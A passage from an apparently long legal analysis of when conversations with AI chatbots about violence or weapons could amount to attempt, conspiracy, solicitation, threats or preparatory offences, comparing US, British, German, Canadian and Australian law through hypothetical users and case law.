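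A Nova Scotia case contrasts with *Geddes*. Elwood Mantley tried to enter a hospital at four in the morning with several weapons, saying he intended to kill his wife, who was a patient there. Security staff stopped him before he reached her room. Farrar, writing for the province's Court of Appeal, upheld his conviction for attempted murder. Like Geddes, Mantley had not reached a victim, but he had said whom he meant to kill and was on his way to her.

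German law treats conduct as an attempt only at a late stage. Under section 22 of the Criminal Code, a person attempts a crime by taking a direct and immediate step towards committing it, judged by their own understanding of what they are doing. Obtaining the necessary tools is normally still preparation. Lehnert would probably not have been guilty of attempted murder in Germany, although German prosecutors, like those elsewhere, can charge separate offences of preparation.

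### Harmless weapons and changes of heart

A chatbot may give a would-be poisoner instructions that do not work, either by mistake or because its developer trained it to leave out the vital part. A user who followed them and failed could rarely use that failure as a defence. Lawyers call this factual impossibility, meaning that the person would have committed a crime if the facts had been as they believed. The Congressional Research Service concludes that impossibility offers "no real obstacle to conviction" in American federal courts.

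English law is similar. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who thought the harmless powder he was handling was an illegal drug. In 2015 an English jury convicted Mohammed Ali of attempting to possess a chemical weapon after he ordered ricin online from an FBI agent, who sent him a harmless powder. Ali said he had only been curious. German courts can also punish an attempt that was bound to fail, but may reduce or drop the punishment if no reasonable person would have expected it to succeed.

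Impossibility does matter when the person's goal is not a crime. Someone who buys a legal chemical in the mistaken belief that it is banned has generally not committed a criminal attempt.

Countries differ more over whether giving up is a defence. The Model Penal Code allows the defence if the person abandons the crime completely and voluntarily, but not if they merely postpone it or stop because success has become less likely. German law also does not punish an attempt if the person voluntarily stops. American federal courts allow no such defence once the person has taken a substantial step. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, confirmed this in the case of Laith Alebbini. His substantial step towards joining a terrorist group was collecting his boarding passes at Cincinnati airport and heading for security. English law also has no general defence of withdrawal from an attempt.

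A message such as "I can't go through with it" could therefore clear a user in one country but only shorten their sentence in another. The change of mind would have to be genuine, and a user who stopped because the provider had closed their account would struggle to show that they stopped voluntarily.

### Why talk is rarely enough

In *United States v. Gladish*, a federal appeals court in Chicago overturned a conviction based on chat-room messages (Posner, 2008). The defendant, a 35-year-old man, had proposed sex to a government agent he believed was a 14-year-old girl. He talked about travelling to meet her but made no arrangements. Posner accepted that the messages were far from harmless but found no substantial step towards enticing a minor. The law does not punish people for saying that they want to kill someone, he wrote, "because most such talk doesn't lead to action". If talk were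 enough, a man would be guilty of attempted robbery whenever he said he was going to rob a bank.

For Posner, the substantial step separates people who pose real threats from those who are "all hot air". Agreeing on a time and place, booking a hotel room or buying a ticket could each have been enough. These are small acts, but they take some effort or money and commit the person to a plan. Posner's court, the Seventh Circuit, restated the rule in *United States v. Zawada*.

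The rule has limits. In *U.S. v. Chambers* (2011), as summarised by the Illinois State Bar Association, an appeals court upheld a conviction based on 14 months of online conversations, although the defendant had never travelled to meet the supposed child. A jury could conclude that he meant to meet her and was not just talking about sex. Courts can go further in terrorism cases. In *United States v. Farhane* (2011), another appeals court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had sworn loyalty to al-Qaeda in front of an undercover agent, promised to treat its wounded fighters and supplied his telephone numbers.

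These exceptions depend on the particular crime. Enticement consists of persuading someone, so the defendant commits it largely by talking. The doctor's crime was putting himself at a terrorist group's disposal, and his promise came close to doing that. A person who asks a chatbot about poison has not persuaded anyone or joined anything, and would still have to make the poison and use it.

Khalid Aldawsari was much more like the users who worry AI providers. A Saudi citizen who had come to the United States to study chemical engineering, he bought nearly all the chemicals for a powerful explosive over several months in 2010 and 2011. He also listed targets, including former President George W. Bush's home in Dallas. A jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and the judge sentenced him to life in prison.

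Aldawsari complained that the trial judge had told the jury that "some preparations" could amount to an attempt. Davis (2014), in *United States of America v. Khalid Ali-M. Aldawsari*, rejected the complaint because the judge had also told jurors that they must find a substantial step beyond mere preparation. The appeal did not address whether having the chemicals would have been enough on its own. The government had relied heavily on what the FBI found in Aldawsari's flat and on his computer, and Davis mentions his journals and emails but no web searches. Without those writings, the prosecution could have shown only that a chemical engineering student owned some chemicals.

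Online research played a similar part in the case of Tairod Pugh, an American air force veteran who flew to Turkey in 2015 to join Islamic State. His web searches for border crossings into Syria helped to show why he was travelling, and the flight was the act. In both cases the defendant's private words and searches were evidence of his purpose, but prosecutors also needed to prove an act.

### Trying the tests on the users

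User A, the student, has not committed an attempt under any of the tests. User B has repeatedly asked for production instructions, rewording the request. A prosecutor might argue that this shows determination, just as Coats treated Lehnert's search for another gun shop as a sign of it. But Lehnert was collecting parts, and the jury already knew what she wanted them for, while User B has received only refusals and has given no purpose.

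User C and User E come closer to an attempt if User C's purchases are real and User E's agent has placed the order. The table assumes that the police later prove that both intended to kill, and that User D means what they say. The results are estimates for attempted murder, not for any separate offence of possessing materials.

| Test | Users C and E, with materials | User D, with a stated target and no means |
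|---|---|---|
| Last act | No | No |
| Physical proximity | No | No |
| Dangerous proximity | Possibly, if the weapon is nearly ready and could kill many people | No |
| Indispensable element | Only if nothing essential is missing | No |
| Probable desistance | Depends on how determined they seem | Probably not |
| Abnormal step | Probably | Unclear, since talk may not count as a step |
| Unequivocality | Only if the materials have no innocent use | No |
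| Substantial step | Quite possibly | No |
| English law | Probably not | No |
| Canadian law | Possibly | Probably not |
| German law | No | No |

User D is among the furthest from an attempt, even though what they wrote is the most alarming. It may be a criminal threat, but that is a different offence.

User E's instruction to the AI agent resembles the last item on the Model Penal Code's list, soliciting an innocent agent. The usual example of an innocent agent is a courier who delivers a poisoned parcel without knowing what is in it. An AI agent that orders chemicals for an undisclosed purpose is in much the same position. But the drafters had people in mind, and a court might instead treat the software as User E's tool, like a timer or a remote control. User E would still be responsible for what they did with it.

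A more serious problem with the comparison is that the Code's example applies when the agent's task is an element of the crime, and buying chemicals is not an element of murder. It can be an element of a crime of acquiring a banned weapon or its ingredients, so the example fits those crimes well. For murder, User E is in roughly the same position as someone who went to the shop.

The agent may also refuse, as Peaslee's employee did. Holmes still thought the offer could count against Peaslee, because Peaslee would have had nothing left to do if the man had agreed. The same reasoning would apply to an instruction to carry out the whole attack. But User E has asked only for materials and would still have to make the weapon and use it.

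A question to a chatbot is therefore almost never an attempt by itself, but it can become important evidence later. The soldier in the Las Vegas Cybertruck case had probably not attempted a crime under any of these tests when he asked ChatGPT his questions. If the police had stopped him on the road with the truck loaded, he could have said the fireworks were for New Year's Eve, but the chat log would have made that very hard to believe.

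## Can talking to an AI amount to conspiracy, solicitation or a threat?

A question to a chatbot is almost never a criminal attempt, but people can commit conspiracy, solicitation and criminal threats with little more than words. A threat can be a crime even if the speaker never meant to carry it out. Each of these offences normally involves a second person, who agrees to the plan, hears the request or receives the threat. It is doubtful whether a chatbot can take that person's place.

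### Conspiracy

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, made by people who intend the crime to happen. Many American jurisdictions also require an overt act, meaning something that one of them does to further the plan. CCRC's *First Draft of Report No. 12*, a 2017 proposal for the criminal code of Washington, D.C., requires at least two people to "purposely agree" to commit the crime or help with it, and one of them to then carry out an overt act. The act can be lawful and trivial, such as hiring a car. English law does not require an overt act.

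Conspiracy therefore applies much earlier than attempt. The men in *Rizzo* who drove around looking for a man carrying a payroll were not close enough to a robbery for attempt, but their plan to rob him and the drive to find him would normally be enough for conspiracy. The usual justification is that partners encourage each other, divide the work and find it harder to back out than a person acting alone.

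If the two people behind User F have agreed to kill, almost anything either of them does next could be the overt act, so asking the chatbot an otherwise lawful question could complete a serious crime. The provider would see the question but probably not the agreement, which the two may have made in person. A reviewer might notice the word "we", but people also use it when writing about their families and laboratories.

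Under the Model Penal Code's conspiracy section, which the online casebook H2O reproduces, a person who abandons the agreement remains part of the conspiracy until they tell the other conspirators or the police, so telling only the chatbot would not be enough.

### Can a chatbot be the second conspirator?

American federal courts require at least two people who really agree before they find a conspiracy. If there are only two and one is pretending, as an undercover officer would be, the other has not conspired. The Supreme Court of Canada took the same view in 1954. A chatbot that replies "I'm in" has no intention that a court would recognise, so a lone user cannot conspire with it under this rule.

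Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant can be guilty of conspiracy for agreeing with another person, whatever that person secretly thought, so someone who plots with an undercover officer can be guilty. The Code still requires a second person, and its definition of a person covers human beings and some organisations, not software. A user who mistook a chat-room bot for a human accomplice would be a closer case. A prosecutor could argue that the mistake was no defence, just as mistakenly using a harmless weapon is usually no defence to a charge of attempt. That argument would rarely apply to people who use ChatGPT or Claude, because they generally know they are talking to an AI.

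Some scholars are more willing to treat software as a party. Asil and Wollmann (2024), in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, imagine a company's language model proposing a price-fixing deal to a rival's pricing manager, who accepts. They argue that this satisfies the legal requirements of agreement and intent. But in their example, the company using the model profits from the deal, and a human agrees to it. An AI provider whose model goes along with a user's murder plan has not agreed to anything, and has usually trained the model to refuse.

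*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person. This could be useful when someone has to answer for what the system did. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers punishing AI directly because some cases have no identifiable human criminal. That problem doesn't arise when a user asks for help with a massacre, because the user is the obvious person to prosecute.

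The best argument for extending conspiracy to chatbots is that a chatbot can encourage a user and share the planning, much as a human partner does. But the result would be odd, because two users could type the same words and only the one whose chatbot failed to refuse would be a conspirator.

### The officer who wrote about cannibalism

The closest precedent for judging conversations about violence is *United States v. Valle*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in 2015. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, spent his evenings on a fetish website discussing how he would kidnap, cook and eat women he knew. His wife found the chats after installing spyware on their laptop and contacted federal authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the appeals court upheld that decision with one judge dissenting.

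Valle had chatted with 24 people. Prosecutors accepted that his chats with 21 of them were fantasy, but said that the other three were real conspirators. The lead FBI agent testified that he had picked out chats with the dates, names and activities of a real crime. Eight to ten agents and about two prosecutors had helped to sort the chats, yet the judges could find no meaningful difference between the two groups. Both included planned dates, prices, surveillance, chloroform and human-sized ovens. One evening, Valle discussed kidnapping a woman in a chat that prosecutors called real, and an hour later he discussed kidnapping the same woman in one they called fantasy.

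This is awkward for AI companies because the agent was looking for much the same things as OpenAI's reviewers, who consider a user's target, means and timing. Valle's chats included all three but had no solid connection to the world outside them. He never obtained the rope or the chloroform, never learned his partners' real names, and withheld the address of a woman he was supposedly planning to abduct with one of them. When the planned dates passed, the men started discussing someone else.

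Valle had also searched online for how to kidnap someone and how to make chloroform. The court accepted that searches can be evidence of intent, but held that an interest in a crime "does not by itself prove intent". He had met one of the women for lunch during the weeks he was writing about abducting her, though he brought his wife and baby.

Valle's wife may still have been right to report him. The judges were deciding whether the evidence could prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and they accepted that a jury might find "some incriminating evidence" in it, which may well be enough for a referral. But the suspicion did Valle serious harm, because he spent 20 months in detention before the trial judge cleared him of conspiracy.

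Courts may be less lenient when the talk is about terrorism. The legal news site Above the Law contrasted Valle's case with *United States v. Hassan*, in which another appeals court upheld terrorism-conspiracy convictions. The site bluntly summarised much of the evidence against Hassan as his liking guns and posting in favour of jihad on Facebook.

Conversations with a chatbot can be even harder to interpret than Valle's, because the chatbot may write much of the story. If a user starts a thriller and the chatbot suggests the target and the date, the log will contain a plan that the user didn't devise.

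### Solicitation

Solicitation is complete as soon as someone asks another person to commit a crime and means it, even if the other person refuses. Under the Model Penal Code, it also covers a request for help that would make the other person an accomplice. If User C told a chemist that they wanted to poison a crowd and needed instructions, this could be solicitation even if the chemist hung up. Typing the same words to a chatbot probably isn't solicitation, because User C has not asked a person, even though User C is just as dangerous.

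The Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* raises a similar problem about accomplices. It argues that software cannot want a crime to succeed, but asks how much that should matter legally when the software helps and seems in every way to have a goal.

The position changes if the AI passes the request on to a human. If User E's agent advertised for someone to carry out an attack, or wrote to a laboratory worker offering money for a stolen sample, User E would have solicited a person through the agent. Under the Code, this is true even if the message never arrives. An ordinary order to a supplier is not solicitation, because nobody has asked the supplier to commit a crime.

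### Threats

The main federal statute on threats makes it a crime to send "any threat to injure the person of another" across state lines, with a maximum sentence of five years. Columbia Law School's *United States of America v. Meredith Grey* (2026), an invented case for student advocates, quotes the statute and explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant transmitted a communication containing a threat to injure or kidnap someone.

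Anthony Elonis posted violent lyrics on Facebook about his estranged wife and others, and the trial judge let the jury convict him if a reasonable person would have seen the posts as threats. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury also had to consider his state of mind.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that the Constitution allows a conviction for making threats only if the speaker was at least reckless. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a reckless speaker knows of a substantial risk that others will take the words as a threat of violence and goes ahead anyway. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of unwanted messages to a singer. *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (Birnholtz and Kugler, 2026) describes the resulting concern that stalkers who were delusional, or claimed to be,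 would be difficult to convict.

Florida's statute matters most here because prosecutors used it to charge the woman who told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. An older version required the defendant to send the threat to someone. Timothy O'Leary posted a threat against a relative on Facebook and argued that he had not sent it to anybody. He lost and received a ten-year prison sentence, according to Insurance Journal (2013). The judges reasoned that he had sent the threat once he displayed it and the relative or a family member saw it. *Written Threat to Kill or Do Bodily Injury*, a page for people facing this charge, quotes their explanation.

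The legislature later removed the requirement that a threat be sent to a particular recipient. The *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) make it a felony to "send, post, or transmit" a threat to kill or to commit a mass shooting or act of terrorism "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A Florida District Court of Appeal (2020) noted that posting a threat on social media had become enough for the offense, whether or not the writer directed it at anyone.

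Read literally, those words could well cover messages to a chatbot. A message to Claude travels to Anthropic's computers, where staff may read it, as they did in the Florida case. The privacy policy that lets Anthropic pass such messages to the police had taken effect about two weeks earlier, according to Constantin. But the same reading would cover a diary kept in an online notes app whose staff might be able to open it, and it would be strange for a private diary to become a felony because of where its owner stored it.

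The mental element could provide a better limit. In *B.W.B., A Child v. State of Florida* (2023), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal restated its earlier rule that a defendant must intend the message as a threat or know that someone will view it as one. That is stricter than the recklessness standard in *Counterman*. A woman who really thought of Claude as a diary would not have expected anyone to read her messages, so it is hard to see how she could have known that a reader would feel threatened. A user who knew that staff review such messages, and wanted the sheriff to hear about them, would have a much weaker defence. As these arrests become better known, more users will struggle to claim that they expected privacy.

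Without that mental element, the statute would cover some absurd cases. In the Office of the Public Defender, Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a defence lawyer points out that someone who forwards a bomb threat to the police has literally transmitted a threat. The lawyer argued that the statute was unconstitutional because it mentions no mental state, but a Florida appeals court rejected the challenge in January 2025. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the case that November.

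Private writing can still help to prove that a separate message was a threat. The boy in *B.W.B.* had sent a friend a photograph of himself in a mask, apparently holding a gun, with the caption "Don't go to school tomorrow". He said it was a joke, and the friend had taken it as one. The police found a kill list in his notebook and searches about school shootings on his school computer, and the judges treated these as evidence that he meant the picture as a threat. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a case involving the game Roblox in which the prosecution relied on what the defendant had typed on a computer where his uncle had installed a keylogger, a program that records keystrokes.

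The police may arrest someone on less. In October 2026, officers in Daytona Beach arrested a 15-year-old girl who had allegedly typed "how to kill the president" and "im just kidding" on a school laptop, according to *Florida teen arrested for typing 'how to kill the president'* (Frigerio, 2026). The first phrase looks more like a search than a threat.

English law would make User D harder to convict. A person commits the offence of threatening to kill only if they make the threat to another person and intend that person to fear it will be carried out. Canada's offence covers anyone who knowingly "utters" a threat, even if the target never hears it. But the speaker must mean it to intimidate someone or to be taken seriously. User D might have committed neither offence if they believed that only software would respond.

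### Which conversations already contain a crime?

The table covers only conspiracy, solicitation and threats, and leaves aside separate offences such as possessing dangerous materials.

| User | Is a crime already complete? | What the provider would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A, curious student | No | Nothing more |
| B, persistent questions | No | Whether a human partner exists |
| C, claims to have materials | No, if acting alone | Whether a human partner exists |
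| D, names a place to attack | Possibly a threat, especially in Florida | Whether User D expected anyone to read it |
| E, uses an agent to buy materials | Only if the agent asks a human to commit or assist a crime | What the agent sent, and to whom |
| F, two people | Yes, if they have agreed and any required overt act has followed | Whether they agreed, and on what |

If a provider reported only users who appear to have already committed a crime, it would pick out the wrong people. User D may have committed a felony without having any way to hurt anyone, while User C can gather materials for months without committing any of these three offences. Whether a user was reported would also depend on where they live, since the same message might be a crime in Florida but not in England. A complete threat gives the police something to act on immediately, but it is poor evidence that the person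 can build a weapon.

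## Which laws already punish preparing a mass-casualty attack?

User C, who claims to have bought materials, has probably not attempted murder in England or Germany, and a person acting alone cannot commit conspiracy. But User C may already have committed another serious crime. Many legislatures have decided that the general law of attempt applies too late for mass-casualty weapons, so they have added preparatory offences, which punish a specific act of preparation such as possessing a toxin or collecting instructions. In 2018 German police found ricin, a deadly toxin, in a flat in Cologne. Two years later a court in Düsseldorf sentenced the man who had made it to ten years in prison for producing a biological weapon and preparing an attack, although he had not yet tried to kill anyone.

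### Having the weapon, or something to make it from

The US Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022), known as section 175, makes it a crime to develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The maximum sentence is life in prison. The section defines "for use as a weapon" to include any purpose other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the defendant knowingly had the agent and had no peaceful purpose for it. They don't have to prove that the defendant had planned an attack or chosen a victim, place or date.

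In 2001, Congress added a lesser offence with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. It applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify in the circumstances. A person with no believable reason for having a flask of toxin can be guilty even if nobody learns what they meant to do with it. The offence exempts agents still in their natural environment, so a gardener doesn't break this law by growing a poisonous plant.

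For chemicals, the equivalent is section 229, the US Code's *Prohibited activities*, which bans knowingly making, acquiring, possessing, using or threatening to use a chemical weapon. According to the US Code's *Definitions*, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient used to make one) is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and research. The same chemical can therefore be a legal farm supply or a chemical weapon, depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

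Read literally, that definition covers many small crimes. After Carol Anne Bond found out that her husband had made another woman pregnant, she repeatedly put a toxic chemical on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles, according to the Congressional Research Service. The woman suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing a chemical weapon, and she pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal.

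The Supreme Court unanimously ruled in Bond's favour in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an ordinary speaker wouldn't call her substances a chemical weapon, and that Congress must clearly indicate if it wants such a statute to cover purely local crimes. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought that the statute plainly covered her and that Congress had no power to go so far.

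*Bond* offers little help to someone planning a mass poisoning. Roberts noted that most earlier prosecutions under section 229 had involved terrorist plots or substances that could badly harm many people. In 2018 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Cheng Le, who had tried to buy ricin online from an undercover FBI agent. The court rejected Le's argument that *Bond* should narrow section 175 too.

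Section 2332a of the US Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, "Use of weapons of mass destruction", applies at a later stage of preparation than the other two laws. It punishes using a bomb or a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, threatening to use one, and attempting or conspiring to do so, but not possessing one. Prosecutors who charged Khalid Aldawsari under this section therefore had to show that his chemicals, together with his journals and list of targets, amounted to a substantial step toward using a weapon.

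British law on possession is similar to American law. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans developing, producing, acquiring or keeping an agent or toxin of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 bans chemical weapons in similar terms. Both Acts carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and neither requires a political motive. For bombs, prosecutors can use the Explosive Substances Act 1883, which covers anyone who has explosives, or the materials for making them, in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that they have no lawful purpose. The defendant then has to show a lawful purpose. Canada requires a licence to keep dangerous pathogens and toxins and a lawful excuse to keep explosives, and a separate Act bans chemical weapons.

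Prosecutors can intervene even earlier by charging someone with attempting to possess a weapon. Le never had any ricin, and neither did Mohammed Ali, the British man who received harmless powder from the FBI. Whether ordering a poison counts as an attempt depends on the crime, because the order is nearly the last thing a buyer has to do to possess the poison but is a long way from murder. User E, who tells an AI agent to order the materials, would probably not be guilty of attempted murder in England but could well be guilty of attempted possession, if the materials are themselves banned and User E knows what they are for.

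### Helping somebody else prepare

Two American statutes apply to people who supply knowledge. Congress passed one of them, section 842(p) of Title 18, in 1999. It bans teaching someone to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to do so, if the speaker intends the information to help in a federal crime of violence or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* reports that the bill took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about free speech. By then, the Justice Department had found that terrorist "cookbooks" were readily available on the internet and elsewhere.

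Jarrett Smith, a soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas, sent bomb-making instructions to an undercover FBI agent who claimed to be planning an attack. He pleaded guilty under section 842(p) and received 30 months in prison in 2020. The section covered Smith for sending the instructions, but it would not have covered a real attacker for reading them.

Section 2339A bans giving "material support", which the US Code defines to include money, lodging, lethal substances, training and expert advice. The giver must know or intend that the support will be used to prepare or carry out one of a long list of crimes, including those in sections 175, 229 and 2332a. Section 2339A doesn't require a terrorist group or a political cause, although its heading mentions terrorists. *Terrorist Material Support* (Doyle, 2023) describes it and its companion, section 2339B, as among the anti-terrorism statutes that federal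 prosecutors use most.

User F is two people who share an account. If one works out a method so that the other can poison people, the first may be guilty of material support even without wanting anyone to die, because knowing the other's plan is enough. The law counts teaching a "specific skill" as training, but not passing on "general knowledge", so explaining to a friend how vaccines work would not qualify.

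Both sections also create a legal risk for providers. A company isn't guilty merely because its model answers a dangerous question, since nobody there knows what the user intends. But if a human reviewer concludes from the conversation that the user is planning an attack, and the company leaves the account open while the model keeps giving technical help, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew about the plan. No obvious precedent settles whether a reviewer's knowledge can be combined with a model's answers to make the company guilty. A cautious lawyer would still tell the company to close the account, which would deal with the legal risk without anyone calling the police.

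### Any act of preparation at all

Britain has gone further for terrorism. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends to commit an act of terrorism, or to help someone else commit one, is guilty as soon as they engage in "any conduct in preparation" for it, even if they haven't chosen a particular attack. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Read literally, the law could make a single question to a chatbot enough, but prosecutors would still have to prove the intention, and a question alone would hardly ever do that.

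Section 101.6 of Australia's Criminal Code creates a similar offence, also with a maximum sentence of life. Faheem Lodhi, a Sydney architect, was one of the first people convicted under Australia's new preparation laws. He had asked a supplier about the price of chemicals that could be used in explosives, collected maps of the electricity grid, and kept handwritten notes about making explosives and poisons. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2006. Most of what Lodhi did was research, and people now do much of that kind of research with a chatbot.

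German law is more specific. Section 89a of the Criminal Code, which dates from 2009, lists the acts of preparation that count, including making or obtaining certain weapons, obtaining essential ingredients, and giving or receiving instruction in how to use them. It applies only if the person is preparing a serious act of violence that would endanger the state or its constitutional order. Lawyers generally don't regard merely reading a manual as "receiving instruction". Using a chatbot that answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes is harder to classify, because the chatbot acts like a teacher but isn't a person.

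The general preparation offences in all three countries therefore require some kind of motive. In Britain, an attack counts as terrorism only if the attacker wants to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so section 5 doesn't cover someone who prepares to kill a crowd out of hatred, boredom or a wish to be famous.

The case of Axel Rudakubana drew wide attention to this gap. In July 2024 he murdered three girls with a knife at a dance class in Southport, in the north of England. Police then found ricin and an al-Qaeda training manual at his home, but prosecutors found no ideology behind the attack. The government asked Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, what should change. In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Hall (2025) proposed a new offence rather than a wider definition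 of terrorism, which he thought was already wide enough. According to Hello Rayo's *New offence over planning mass killings recommended following Southport murders*, the offence would apply to anyone who intends to kill two or more people and makes any preparation to do so, with a maximum sentence of life.

English law already punishes some preparation for an attack without an ideology, at least when it involves the weapons that matter here. Rudakubana pleaded guilty to producing a biological toxin, which was a crime whatever his motive, and the police could have arrested him for it before the attack if they had known. The UK government therefore overstated the gap in 2026 when it told Parliament that for a person planning such an attack "there is no crime on the statute book". The gap does exist for knives, vehicles and written plans, and the government has since promised legislation to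 close it. If Parliament adopts Hall's wording, motive will no longer be decisive in English law, and User C and User D could both be guilty once prosecutors prove an intention to kill and some preparation.

### Can reading the answer be a crime?

The British offences discussed so far require either a dangerous object or a proven intention. The *Terrorism Act 2000* goes further in two sections. Section 57 covers possessing any article in circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that it is for a terrorist purpose. Section 58 originally covered collecting or recording information that a terrorist would probably find useful in planning or carrying out an attack, or possessing a document containing such information. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant is a terrorist or ever wanted to become one, so Rudakubana could also plead guilty under section 58 for having the manual.

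In 2019, Parliament extended section 58 to anyone who "views, or otherwise accesses" such a document over the internet, and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years. The government's first draft required three viewings, but the final version requires one. A reasonable excuse is a defence. The 2019 changes added examples of reasonable excuses, which are that the person was working as a journalist, was doing academic research, or didn't know and had no reason to believe that the document contained information of that kind.

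Parliament was thinking of web pages and videos. Section 58 seems not to have been tested on a chatbot's answer, but the wording fits fairly well. The Act defines a "record" to include an electronic one, and an answer appears on the user's screen over the internet and usually stays in the account's history. A defence lawyer could say that the user didn't access a record, because the text didn't exist until the user asked for it. But section 58 also covers making a record by means of the internet and possessing one, so the lawyer would need an argument against those too.

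The user's request would then matter a great deal. A student who asks why nerve agents are banned and gets practical instructions had no reason to expect them. User B kept asking for such instructions, and could hardly claim to be surprised when the model eventually provided them.

If the model refuses every request, User B has no document and hasn't committed the full offence. But a prosecutor could charge an attempt, arguing that User B did everything they could to get the instructions and failed only because the model refused. Sending a request for a prohibited document looks like more than mere preparation. A British user could therefore commit a crime by asking a question, even when the provider's safeguards work as intended.

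The United States has no equivalent of section 58. Section 842(p) applies to people who teach or distribute the information, and the nearest federal offence for the recipient, section 2339D, covers only military-type training from a foreign terrorist organisation that the government has listed. The same conversation could therefore be a crime in Leeds but lawful in Ohio. German and Australian law fall between the two. Section 91 of the German Criminal Code punishes a person who obtains instructions in order to commit a serious attack that endangers the state. Section 101.5 of Australia's Code applies only if the document is connected with a terrorist act and the defendant knows this or is reckless about it. Canada has no close equivalent of section 58.

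The table assumes that User C's purchases are real and that nobody knows User B's purpose.

| | User A, curious student | User B, persistent requests | User C, with materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No crime | No crime in asking or reading | Yes, if C has a biological agent, toxic chemical or chemical precursor and no peaceful purpose |
| Britain | No, especially if the answer leaves out practical instructions | Possibly, under section 58, if the model answers; perhaps an attempt if it refuses | Yes, on much the same basis, or for explosive materials with no lawful object |
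| Germany | No | Only if B wants the instructions for an attack that endangers the state | Yes, if C is making a banned weapon or preparing such an attack |
| Canada | No | Probably not | Yes, for a chemical weapon, an unlicensed pathogen or explosives without a lawful excuse |
| Australia | No | Only if B knows of, or is reckless about, a link to a terrorist act | Yes, for a biological or chemical weapon, or for preparing a terrorist act |

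These laws treat User C quite differently from the law of attempt. In every country in the table, a person who has certain materials and no good reason for having them may already be guilty, even if they are months from using them. A user who writes "I've bought the materials" may therefore be confessing to a completed crime, and a provider that reports only imminent risks would miss it. The claim still has to be true, and the materials have to be ones the law covers. Buying glassware and a fridge is not an offence under section 175, although it might help to prove an attempt.

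### Research, curiosity and thought

Critics object that these offences punish people for what they think or read. In 2018 Joseph Cannataci, then the United Nations special rapporteur on privacy, said that Britain's plan to criminalise viewing material online came close to creating a thought crime. He saw a fundamental difference between forming an intention and acting on it. Researchers also complain that their work can look just like preparation.

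Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. When his wife died in her sleep in 2004, the emergency workers he had called noticed his laboratory equipment, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. A grand jury charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed those charges in 2008. Section 175's exception for peaceful purposes ultimately protected him, but he spent four years under investigation or indictment.

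Courts have mostly responded to the objection by reading these statutes narrowly. In *R v Zafar* (2008), the English Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five young men who had collected extremist material. It held that section 57 requires a direct connection between the article and an act of terrorism, so owning propaganda that might inspire someone isn't enough. In *R v K*, decided at the same time, the court limited section 58 to information that gives practical help to a terrorist, which excludes both a book arguing for holy war and a train timetable.

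Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach to section 89a in 2014. It upheld the section, but only if read to require that the defendant had firmly decided to carry out the attack. Someone who gathers materials but has not decided whether to use them is not guilty. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the country's main terrorism offence in *R v Khawaja* (2012), partly because prosecutors must prove that the defendant specifically meant to make a terrorist group more capable.

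An intent requirement protects innocent people much better than a defence of reasonable excuse. Where intent is part of the crime, prosecutors need evidence of it to convict. Under section 58, the defendant must raise the excuse, although prosecutors then have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In *R v G* (2009), a prisoner with schizophrenia had collected information about explosives to annoy prison staff, and the House of Lords held that this could not be a reasonable excuse. A teenager who repeatedly asks a chatbot for weapons instructions just to test whether it will provide them might not have a reasonable excuse either.

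Having a defence also does not prevent arrest. In 2008 the police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student researching terrorism at the University of Nottingham. He had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual, apparently the one later found at Rudakubana's home, from a US government website. He had about as good an excuse as anyone could, but the police held him for nearly a week before releasing him without charge. They later paid him £20,000.

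## What does United States law require or allow a provider to report?

No federal law requires an AI provider to tell the police that a user is planning violence or asking how to make a weapon. Van Dort concludes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that OpenAI would have broken no American law by not reporting the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Federal law may even restrict such reports. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids online services to disclose what their users write, with some exceptions. If the Act covers chatbots, a provider that wants to report a user has to find an exception that fits.

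### The emergency exception

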